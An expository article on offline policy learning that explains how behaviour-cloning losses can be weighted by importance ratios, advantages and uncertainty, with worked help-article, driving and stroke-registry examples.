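# Weighting training examples by importance, advantage and epistemic uncertainty in offline policy learning

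## Learning a policy from a fixed and imperfect dataset

Offline policy learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. The record might hold the treatments doctors chose for their patients, the articles a website showed its visitors, or the way people drove. The program cannot try other decisions to see how they turn out. Some of the decisions in the record were bad, and some kinds of decision occur so rarely that nobody can tell from the record whether they were good. One family of remedies gives some training examples more influence than others on what the program learns.

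Most reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act from rewards, relies on trial and error. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this is often not an option, because patients, students and customers are hard to simulate accurately and an untrained program that experimented on real ones could do serious harm. A log of normal operations can be collected without such experiments.

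### States, actions and returns

Driving logs are a convenient example. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained driving policies on about 200,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of human driving. Each scene lasts nine seconds, with ten time steps per second. At every step, the *state* s describes the car's speed and acceleration, the 15 nearest road users, the lanes, the traffic lights and the route ahead. The *action* a is an acceleration and a steering angle. The *reward* r is a numerical score for that step. The driving logs don't include rewards, so Guillen-Perez wrote a formula that raises the reward for progress along the route and lowers it for an impending collision or a rough ride.

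The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Guillen-Perez set γ to 0.95, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 36% of an immediate one.

A *policy* π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* μ is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the log. For driving data, μ is a mixture of the policies of many human drivers with different habits. The *target policy* is the one being trained or evaluated. Offline reinforcement learning is the search for a target policy with a high expected return using only the fixed log.

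Three more quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define Q(s,a) as the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy also picks the first action, so it is the average of Q over the policy's choices. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s). If drivers approaching a yellow light can expect a return of 5 on average, and those who brake can expect 7, braking has an advantage of 2.

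### Copying the log, and drifting away from it

The simplest way to use a log is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the logged action from the logged state and ignores the rewards. The usual penalty on each example is −log π(a|s), which is zero if the policy gave the logged action probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Every example has the same weight, so the clone copies bad decisions as faithfully as good ones. As *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it often cannot do better than the behaviour policy, which is a serious drawback when the people in the log were not experts.

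A clone can also do worse than the people it copies, because it learned from the states they reached but has to act in the states its own actions lead to. This mismatch, in states or in actions, is called *distribution shift*. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured it at ordinary road junctions. Four leading driving models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully when every plan started from a state that a human driver had reached. In photorealistic simulators, where each camera view depends on the car's own last move, the same models passed 9 to 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The paper also compared the two situations directly for one of the models. Its plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when they started from the human driver's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

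The worst case for a cloned policy depends on the length of the task. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in states like those in the log, and the task has H steps. An error can carry it into unfamiliar states, where it may keep erring until the end. Each of the H steps can therefore start a run of up to H mistakes, so the classical worst-case bound that Levine and colleagues present grows as H²ε. If the learner could ask an expert for the right action in the states it reaches by itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. For a nine-second drive with 90 steps and ε = 0.001, H²ε is about 8 mistakes and Hε is 0.09.

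*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error of behavior cloning with log loss grows only linearly with H, rather than quadratically, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. Quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary at random, and a driving log that pools many drivers looks more like that case. Larger models also help, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that failures in simulated driving fall as a power law as training compute grows. Still, the six released models that Gao and colleagues tested failed on average in nearly two of every three turns.

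How good a policy can be learned from a fixed dataset depends on *coverage*, meaning whether the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. For actions, Jiang and Xie state the minimum condition as μ(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0, where μ is the behaviour policy and π is the target policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the central challenge of the offline setting, because if the behaviour policy never visits a state that the best policy would pass through, no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy there. Logs from careful drivers, for example, contain few near-crashes, so they offer few examples of how to recover from one. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with over 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation did well in the easy scenarios that the demonstrations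 covered, and adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest ones.

The direct way to fix poor coverage is to collect new data. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. They raised that to 51% with logged driving, then to 76% by letting the model drive and labelling the states it reached. An offline learner can't take that last step because its dataset is fixed.

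Even so, other methods can learn more from a fixed log than cloning does. Guillen-Perez compared cloning with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that learns Q while pushing down its estimates for actions absent from the log. Both used the same logs and network design, and were tested on 1,000 unseen scenarios. The best clone succeeded in 17.3% of them and collided in 31.1%, while the conservative Q-learning policy succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. Part of the improvement came from the hand-written reward, which the clone never used. The clone's training gave extra weight to rare actions, which Guillen-Perez had found useful, but the clone still failed in about five scenarios out of six, so rarity is evidently a poor guide to which examples should get more weight.

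### The weighted loss

All the methods in this family that train a policy by imitation share one formula. Each logged example keeps its cloning penalty, multiplied by a weight w(s,a) that is never negative:

L(π) = Σ w(s,a) · (−log π(a|s)), summed over the examples in the log.

When every weight is 1, weighted training is behaviour cloning. A weight of 0 removes an example, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as including it twice.

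It helps to know what policy this loss favours. Take a single state, let W(a) be the total weight of all examples of action a, and let the policy choose its probabilities freely. Minimising −Σ W(a) log π(a), with the probabilities summing to 1, requires W(a)/π(a) to be the same for every action. Hence

π(a) = W(a) / (sum of W over all actions).

The policy gives each action its share of the total weight. Cloning therefore reproduces the action frequencies in the log, and any other choice of weights shifts them. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the policy. An action that was never logged has W(a) = 0 under any weighting scheme, so weighting cannot make up for missing coverage. For the same reason, it cannot add information about states outside the log. This limitation matters because Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck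 in Offline RL?*, found that unfamiliar states at test time often limit the performance of offline methods.

Different authors put very different things into w. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, use it to guard against a log whose states come in the wrong proportions, for instance because cameras in different rooms record at different rates. In the weighted cloning that Park and colleagues study, w grows with the advantage, so that the policy copies mostly the good actions. Behind such choices lie three separate questions about an example:

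- Would the new policy do this? The importance ratio, which compares the target policy's probability with the behaviour policy's, measures that.
- Was it good? The advantage measures that.
- How much do we know about it? That is a matter of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data and that more data would reduce.

The three kinds of weight can differ for the same example. Suppose one driver in the log shot through a gap in oncoming traffic and arrived early. The return was high, so a weight based on the observed outcome would be large. A cautious new policy would almost never make that move, so its importance ratio would be small. A weight based on epistemic uncertainty would also be small, however high the return, because a single lucky passage is little evidence.

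### Weighting or resampling

A program can apply weights in two ways. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, in which the program draws a random example, computes the gradient of the loss on it (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Let gᵢ be the gradient of −log π on example i, n the number of examples, and w̄ the mean weight.

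- Weighting draws each example with probability 1/n and uses wᵢgᵢ. The expected gradient is (1/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ.
- Resampling draws example i with probability wᵢ/(n·w̄) and uses w̄·gᵢ. The expected gradient is Σ [wᵢ/(n·w̄)] · w̄·gᵢ, which again comes to (1/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ.

Weighting and resampling produce the same step on average, but weighting produces an occasional huge step where resampling produces many ordinary ones. The mean squared size of the gradient is (1/n) Σ wᵢ²|gᵢ|² for weighting and (w̄/n) Σ wᵢ|gᵢ|² for resampling, so a large weight is squared only in the first expression.

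An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared weighting with resampling on small examples. In one of them, a group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its members get a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and everyone else gets 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If every gradient has length 1 before weighting, the mean square is 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 6² ≈ 3.8 for weighting and 1 for resampling. The loss in this example has two minima, and the better one belongs to the under-sampled group. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, a weighted run that began right beside the better minimum ended up in the worse one after a few steps, while a resampled run that began further away stayed close to the better one. The paper's stability conditions give a largest safe learning rate at the better minimum of 1/3 for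 weighting and 2 for resampling. These are toy functions of a single parameter, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a big network, but the gradient noise depends on the squared weight in a network of any size.

Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019) proved in *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* that resampling never has higher variance than weighting the updates when the size of an example's update is unrelated to its weight. Resampling can have higher variance if the lightly weighted examples have the largest gradients. It also adds no information. When a few examples carry most of the weight, the program draws those few repeatedly and may never draw some of the others.

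### Effective sample size

A standard way to put a number on that concentration is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted data are worth. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single example has all the weight. Take 100 examples, 99 of them with weight 1 and one with weight 21:

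(Σ wᵢ)² = (99 + 21)² = 14,400
Σ wᵢ² = 99 + 21² = 540, so n_eff = 14,400 / 540 ≈ 27

One heavily weighted example has reduced the dataset's effective size by nearly three quarters. The effective size also determines the noise in training. If all gradients have equal length, the mean squared gradient under weighting is exactly n/n_eff times that under resampling.

Real logs can be much worse. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's experience with a support bot that learned from its own logged choices. In one example, the logging policy takes its top-ranked action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the 20 available actions at random, so each of the other actions has probability 0.005. A new policy that agrees with the top-ranked action only half the time then needs weights of 1/0.005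 = 200 on the rare records that match its other choices. This reduces the effective sample size to 0.01n, or ten thousand for a million logged conversations.

### A running example

One small dataset is enough to compare the different kinds of weight. The log holds 100 records of a single decision with three possible actions, such as which of three help articles to show a customer. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nothing follows the decision, so the return equals the reward, and Q for each action is its true success rate. The learner is given every column of this table except the last.

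| Action | Times logged | Successes | Observed success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The mean reward in the log is (25 + 16 + 1)/100 = 0.42. Behaviour cloning gives the three actions the same probabilities as in the log, 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, and this policy's true success rate is 0.412. The log's mean is slightly higher because C happened to succeed on its only trial, although its true success rate is 0.2. With equal weights, the effective sample size is 100 even though the log has only one record of C, because the formula uses the weights but not the actions they belong to.

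The best policy always chooses B and succeeds two-thirds of the time. A learner that relied on the observed success rates would choose C instead and succeed less than half as often as the clone.

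## Importance ratios and the correction of distribution shift

The mean reward of 0.42 in the help-article log describes the policy that picked the articles. Suppose the company wants to know how well a different policy would do if it showed A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The log has records of all three articles, but far too many of A and far too few of C for this purpose. Importance ratios correct the proportions by weighting the records.

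### From one policy's average to another's

Let f(a) be any quantity that depends on the action, such as the reward. Its average under the target policy is Σ π(a)f(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ π(a) · f(a) = Σ μ(a) · [π(a)/μ(a)] · f(a)

The right-hand side is an average under the behaviour policy, which logged data can estimate. The fraction in brackets is the importance ratio, written ρ from here on. When the action depends on a state, ρ(s,a) = π(a|s)/μ(a|s). With n one-step records, the estimate of the target policy's value is

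V̂ = (1/n) Σ ρᵢrᵢ

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. This requires the coverage condition, μ(a) > 0 wherever π(a) > 0. If the behaviour policy never takes some action, that action's term drops out of the sum without raising an error. When coverage holds, the expected ratio is exactly 1, because Σ μ(a) · π(a)/μ(a) = Σ π(a) = 1. A log whose average ratio is far from 1 is therefore suspect.

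For the help articles, the calculation goes as follows.

| Action | π | μ | Ratio | Records | Total weight | Contribution to V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 75 | 10 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.08 | 24 | 50 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.40 |

The estimate is 0.77, and the true value is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45. The weights sum to 100 and their squares to about 1,706, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1,706 ≈ 5.9. All of the error comes from the one lucky success with C. If that customer had been dissatisfied, the estimate would have been 0.37. C succeeds one time in five, so the average estimate is 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.45. The method is therefore right on average, even though neither outcome gives the true value.

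Weighting the cloning loss by these ratios would only reproduce the target policy the calculation started from, because the learned policy would match each action's share of the total weight, here 10, 50 and 40 out of 100. The ratios correct the proportions of the data but don't show which actions are good, so they help with learning only when something else supplies that information. The most direct way to learn with them, described by Jiang and Xie, is to compute V̂ for every candidate policy and keep the one with the highest value. Companies do this for one-step problems such as recommendation. In the help-article log, this method would select the policy that always shows C, the same mistake as trusting the observed success rates. That policy's ratio on the single record of C is 100, and its effective sample size is 1.

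The same identity applies to ordinary prediction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) shows that when test inputs are distributed differently from training inputs, multiplying each training loss by the ratio of test density to training density makes the average an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The survey also reports that this weighted training has been unstable in numerical experiments, so several variants flatten the weights and accept some bias.

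Importance sampling can also lower variance, as an example in *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) shows. To estimate how often a quantity that follows a bell curve exceeds 4, one can sample from a wider bell curve, which produces many more values above 4, and use the ratios to correct for the excess. This requires choosing the sampling distribution in advance. An offline learner can't do that because its data has already been logged, but whoever runs the logging system can. When Karampatziakis and colleagues stopped exploring uniformly in Microsoft's support bot and gave higher-ranked candidate answers a higher probability, their offline estimates became much more robust.

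### Ratios for a sequence of decisions

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the states in the log are also in the wrong proportions. A policy that brakes earlier at yellow lights will spend more time waiting at junctions than the drivers in the log did. The ratio can be defined in three ways, which differ in how much of this mismatch they correct.

The simplest method uses only the one-step ratio ρ(s,a), applied to each record separately. This corrects the choice of action within a state but leaves the mix of states as it was in the log. In the driving example, it would give more weight to the records of early braking but no extra weight to the states that follow from it.

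The second option weights whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, times π(a|s) for each action, times the probability T(s′|s,a) of each transition to the next state. The behaviour policy's version has μ in place of π and is otherwise identical, so when one divides the two, everything about the environment cancels:

ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρ_{H−1}, where ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ)

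Computing this product does not require knowing how the environment works. The product corrects the distribution of states as well as actions, because a trajectory that the target policy would often produce gets a large weight, and that weight applies to every state in it. Jiang and Xie note that it also works when the program observes only part of the state.

Later actions cannot change an earlier reward, so the reward at step t needs to be weighted only by the product of ratios up to t. The later ratios average 1, so leaving them out reduces the variance without changing the expected estimate. Bossens (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, goes further and leaves certain states out of the product, which does no harm if the actions taken there do not affect the return. This consistently lowered the variance and improved accuracy in experiments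 in four domains.

The third option is the state-action density ratio. Let d_π(s) be the share of time, discounted by γ, that the target policy spends in state s, and d_μ(s) the behaviour policy's share. The weight of a record is then

[d_π(s)/d_μ(s)] · ρ(s,a)

The second factor corrects the action and the first corrects the state.

| Ratio | Corrects | Leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Actions within each state | How often each state occurs |
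| Product along a trajectory | Actions and states, including their order | Nothing on average, but the variance can be enormous |
| State-action density | How often each state-action pair occurs | Any influence of earlier history that the state omits |

None of the three corrects for lucky outcomes like the single success of C.

### Why products fail over long horizons

Suppose that the ratio at each step averages 1, as it should, and that its square averages 1.1. That is a mild disagreement between the two policies. If the same holds at every step whatever happened before, the square of the product averages 1.1 × 1.1 × …, one factor per step:

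after 10 steps: 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6
after 50 steps: 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117
after 100 steps: 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

In a large log, the effective sample size is about n divided by the mean squared weight. A million trajectories of 100 steps would therefore have an effective sample size of about 73 trajectories.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, work out an example exactly. An agent walks around a circle of states. The behaviour policy steps clockwise with probability p, and the target policy steps anticlockwise with probability p. The variance of the product over H steps is A^H − 1, where

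A = [p³ + (1 − p)³] / [p(1 − p)]

A equals 1.1 when p is about 0.578, so the figures above apply to a behaviour policy that goes clockwise about 58% of the time and a target policy that does so about 42% of the time. The one-step ratios are modest, at 0.73 for a clockwise step and 1.37 for an anticlockwise one, but a typical logged trajectory of 100 steps has about 58 clockwise steps and a weight of about 0.007. The average weight is still 1 because of rare trajectories that look like the target policy's. A trajectory with 42 clockwise steps has a weight of about 154, but only about one in a thousand trajectories from the behaviour policy has 42 or fewer. In a log of a few hundred trajectories, the estimate will usually be much too low, and occasionally much too high.

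Jiang and Xie give the general result in their 2025 theory of offline learning in large state spaces. If no one-step ratio exceeds C, the error of the trajectory-weighted estimate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

V_max · √( C^H · log(1/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible return and the bound omits a constant factor. The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy thus grows as C^H. This is harmless only if C is very close to 1. With C = 1 + 1/H, the term C^H stays below 2.72 at any horizon, but for 100 steps that means the target policy may not make any action more than 1% likelier than the behaviour policy does.

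They also describe a case that plainly should not require an exponential amount of data. There is one state with two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes the first, so each one-step ratio is 2 or 0. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches the target policy, and it gets a weight of about a million while every other trajectory gets zero. A few hundred logged steps would be enough to learn the average reward of the first action, which is all that is needed to evaluate this policy. The product of ratios needs far more data because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case, although all of them pass through the same state.

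### Balancing the flow between states

In the coin-flip problem, the state-action density ratio is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second, regardless of the number of steps. On the circle, both policies visit all states equally often, so d_π/d_μ is 1 and the density ratio equals the one-step ratio, 0.73 or 1.37. Using the density ratio removes the exponential growth in both problems.

The difficulty is that nobody knows d_π. Kimura and Hino review methods that estimate a density ratio from samples of both distributions and warn that accuracy drops sharply when the two are far apart. An offline learner has no samples from the target policy at all. What it can use instead is a constraint that any true distribution of visits must satisfy:

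d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s′) + γ · Σ d_π(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s,a), summed over s and a

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states. An agent is in s′ either because it started there or because it arrived from a previous state, so the equation balances visits to s′ against these two sources.

We can write d_π(s) as w(s) · d_μ(s), where w(s) is the unknown state ratio. The sum on the right then becomes an average over logged transitions from s to s′, each with weight w(s)ρ(s,a). The log supplies everything in the equation except w, so the task is to find a w that makes the two sides equal. Checking this separately for each state is impractical in a large problem, because the log may contain a given s′ only once. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the difference between the two sides by a test function f(s′) and average over the log, which gives one imbalance for each f. They then choose the w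 that minimizes the largest imbalance over a class of test functions. They prove that w is correct exactly when the imbalance is zero for every f. If the class also includes the target policy's value function V, the largest remaining imbalance is an upper limit on the error of the estimated return.

They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, on balancing a pendulum and on controlling traffic lights. In the taxi problem, it was almost as accurate as running the target policy, and it improved as trajectories got longer, while the estimates based on products got worse. These tests are favourable, since the taxi's behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy and a version of it from slightly earlier in training, which made the behaviour and target policies similar.

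The gain exists only when different histories lead to the same states. Jiang and Xie consider a tree-shaped problem, in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. The density ratio is then the product of one-step ratios again, and the error can again grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that in the worst case the error of any estimator must grow exponentially with the horizon. Some later methods use the same constraint to choose density ratios that raise the return instead of matching a given policy.

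### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

If the help-article log had contained two successes with C instead of one, the plain estimate would have been about 1.17, an impossible success rate. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by n:

V̂ = Σ ρᵢrᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

The result is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always stays within their range. With two successes for C it would be 0.83. If every reward went up by 10, the self-normalised estimate would rise by exactly 10, whereas the plain one would rise by 10 times the average ratio, and that average equals 1 only in expectation. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) points out that, in training, a flexible policy can score well on the plain estimate by making the sum of the ratios large or small, without choosing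 better actions. Dividing by the sum removes that incentive.

Self-normalising introduces some bias, which shrinks as the log grows. With a single record, the ratio cancels and the estimate is that record's reward, so it measures the behaviour policy instead of the target policy. A missing rare action also distorts the estimate. A behaviour policy that shows C 1% of the time leaves it out of 37% of logs of length 100. The self-normalised estimate then divides C's share between A and B and gives about 0.61, while the plain estimate counts C's reward as zero and gives about 0.37. Self-normalising often lowers the variance of trajectory weights too, but Liu and colleagues show that on the circle the variance still grows as A^H.

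A different approach is to predict the rewards. The *direct method* fits a model q̂(s,a) of the expected reward and averages its predictions over the target policy's actions. It has no ratios and therefore little variance. But Zenati and colleagues warn that it can be badly biased when the behaviour policy tried only some kinds of action, because the model then has to guess about the rest. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the direct method and uses the ratios to correct its errors:

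V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ,a) + ρᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

The estimate is unbiased if either the ratios or the model is correct. If the ratios are correct, the correction removes the model's errors on average, however poor the model is. If the model is correct, the differences r − q̂ average zero, so wrong ratios don't introduce bias. A good model also lowers the variance, because the large ratios multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards.

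How much a doubly robust estimate lowers the standard error depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In the help-article problem, the plain estimate from 100 records has a standard error of 0.19, and a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model of the success rates would reduce it to 0.17. Most of the noise comes from whether the few customers who see C are satisfied, and no model of success rates predicts that for an individual customer.

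For the actual log, all three ratio-based estimates give 0.77. Each article's share of the log equals its behaviour probability exactly, so the ratios sum to 100 and self-normalising does not change the estimate. For the same reason, the terms in q̂ cancel in the doubly robust formula, whatever the model predicts. For problems with many steps, Jiang and Xie put self-normalising and the doubly robust formula in the same class as the plain product of ratios, with the same kind of exponential dependence on the horizon.

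### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Every ratio has μ(a|s) in its denominator. Microsoft's support bot stored the probability of each answer when it chose the answer, so the probability didn't have to be estimated. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that this could still go wrong when hand-written rules later overrode the bot's choice, because the correct probability of the final answer was hard to work out. Drivers and doctors don't record probabilities, so someone has to fit a model of the behaviour policy, usually by behaviour cloning, and divide by its predictions.

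When μ is estimated, small errors in small probabilities become large errors in the weights. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.005, the ratio doubles. Yet *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) reports that estimating μ from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true μ or estimating it from separate data. Suppose the company showed C with probability 0.02, but C came up only once in 100 records. The true ratio, 0.4/0.02 = 20, would give C half the weight it should have. The ratio based on C's observed frequency, 0.4/0.01 = 40, gives it the right weight. Estimating μ in this way corrects for chance in which actions were taken, but not for chance in their outcomes.

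A hidden cause is a more serious problem. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look frail, and the records don't mention frailty, then even a perfect model of μ(a|s) gives misleading ratios. Patients on the drug will do worse than patients with similar records who aren't on it, and the weighted estimate for the new policy will include that difference.

### Two decisions and 44,894 patients

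In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), the ratios broke down after only two steps. The study used 44,894 patients, all admitted after a 2018 change of guidelines, from a registry of stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Each patient had two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with a choice among six drug strategies for preventing further clots at each. The target policy came from conservative Q-learning.

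The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, compared with a common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee attributes the small effective sample size mainly to one treatment, an anticoagulant alone, which physicians prescribed to only 2.5% of patients. The learned policy recommended it far more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots.

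A weight of nearly 10¹⁵ is too large to be explained by a treatment frequency of 2.5% alone. Even if the learned policy had assigned probability 1 to both decisions, the physicians' probabilities for them would have to average about one in 31 million per decision. Data on 45,000 patients cannot support an estimate that small, so it almost certainly comes from the way the physicians' behaviour was modelled. The average weight also suggests that the model is at fault. If the two reported figures describe the same set of weights, those weights must average at least 2 × 10¹¹, whereas correct ratios average about 1. The ratios would then be wrong as well as noisy.

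Rhee therefore ruled out importance weighting and relied on *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns Q for the target policy by repeated regression. Each round predicts the reward plus the previous round's discounted Q estimate for the next state. At first, the target policy had a small estimated advantage over the physicians of +0.0069 (p = 0.048), on a scale where 0.167 equals one point on a seven-point disability score. When the reward included an extra penalty for early deterioration, the advantage was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

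These gains did not hold up when Rhee corrected the reward, which was based on disability after three months and so depended heavily on how ill a patient was on arrival. Rhee trained a model to predict disability from the patients' condition at admission and kept only the unpredicted part as the reward. The advantage fell to +0.0033 (p = 0.13), and to +0.0025 (p = 0.29) after the same correction to the deterioration penalty. The study's negative conclusion thus comes from correcting the reward, while the failure of the weights removed an independent check on the Q-estimates.

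The remaining part of that check was weak. Under the original reward, a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, about eight times the advantage in question. Under the corrected reward the gap was 0.007, which met Rhee's tolerance of 0.02 but was still twice the estimated advantage. Rhee also concedes that fitted Q-evaluation is reliable only if the network can represent the true Q, which the study could not establish. Better support comes from an analysis without reinforcement learning, which compared patients who did and did not receive statins. There too, correcting the outcome for prognosis removed 75% of the apparent benefit.

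Earlier medical studies may have had the same problem with their weights without anyone noticing. Rhee reviewed three widely cited papers that claimed improvements over doctors' decisions, including a 2018 study of sepsis treatment that based its claim on self-normalised importance sampling. None of the three reported an effective sample size.

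## Advantage weights and the imitation of better actions

Importance ratios can reproduce a target policy from logged data, but they require a target chosen in advance. Advantage weighting computes the target from the log, as the policy with the highest expected advantage among those that stay close to the behaviour policy. A network can then imitate that target using the weighted cloning loss, which weights each logged action by the exponential of its advantage.

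### Deriving the weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the amount by which a new policy π would beat the behaviour policy μ. Let J be a policy's expected return, and let A(s,a) be the advantage of an action when μ makes all the later choices. Then

J(π) − J(μ) = [1/(1 − γ)] · Σ d_π(s) π(a|s) A(s,a), summed over s and a

The advantage of a step is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s). Adding these terms along a trajectory, with discounting, cancels every V except the first and leaves the return minus μ's expected return from the same starting state.

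Since nobody knows d_π, Peng and colleagues replace it with d_μ. This is accurate only while the two policies are similar. They therefore limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)], summed over actions

The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as π favours actions that μ rarely takes. The task is now to maximise Σ π(a|s)A(s,a) while keeping the divergence, averaged over states, at or below a limit ε. The standard tool for this is a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier. For a single state, with β for the KL limit and α for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, it is

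Σ πA + β[ε − Σ π log(π/μ)] + α[1 − Σ π]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

A − β log(π/μ) − β − α = 0

Solving for π gives μ · exp(A/β) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β)

The last step fits a network to π*, by minimising KL(π*‖π) over the logged states. Only the term −Σ π* log π depends on the network. Since π* is μ times a known factor, that term is an average over logged actions of

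[exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)] · (−log π(a|s))

This is the weighted cloning loss. Most programs leave out Z(s) and use w = exp(A/β).

### A ratio to a policy that never ran

Dividing π* by μ gives exp(A/β)/Z(s), so the advantage weight is, up to the normaliser, an importance ratio whose target is an improved policy that has never been run. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) call exp(A/β) an importance weight in *LAPO*. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, gives the same ratio for whole trajectories and includes the normaliser.

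Unlike ordinary importance ratios, this ratio can be computed without the behaviour policy's probabilities. For example, a program can weight a doctor's decision without estimating how likely the doctor was to make it. However, the ratio is only as accurate as the advantage estimate, and the exponential magnifies any error in it. Like other one-step ratios, the ratio also leaves states in the same proportions as in the log.

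Advantage weighting increases the frequency of behaviours that accompany good outcomes, whether or not they caused those outcomes. *HarnessMDP* proves that the frequency of any behaviour changes according to its covariance with the weights. If early braking receives high weights and drivers who brake early also tend to keep left, keeping left will be more common in the weighted data, even if it doesn't affect the reward.

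### Temperature and the lucky record

The multiplier β is the temperature. A large β makes all the weights nearly equal, so training is close to behaviour cloning, while a small β concentrates the weights on the actions with the highest advantages. In the derivation, β follows from the chosen divergence limit ε, but in practice people usually set β directly and accept whatever divergence results.

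In the help-article log, V is the mean reward of 0.42, so the observed success rates give advantages of −0.09 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.58 for C. With β = 1, the weights are 0.92, 1.28 and 1.79. The articles have 75, 24 and 1 records, so they receive about 68%, 30% and 2% of the total weight. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.42, 11.8 and 330, and the single record of C has more weight than all 24 records of B combined.

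| β | A | B | C | Success rate implied by the log | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 44% | 51% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.99 | 0.21 |

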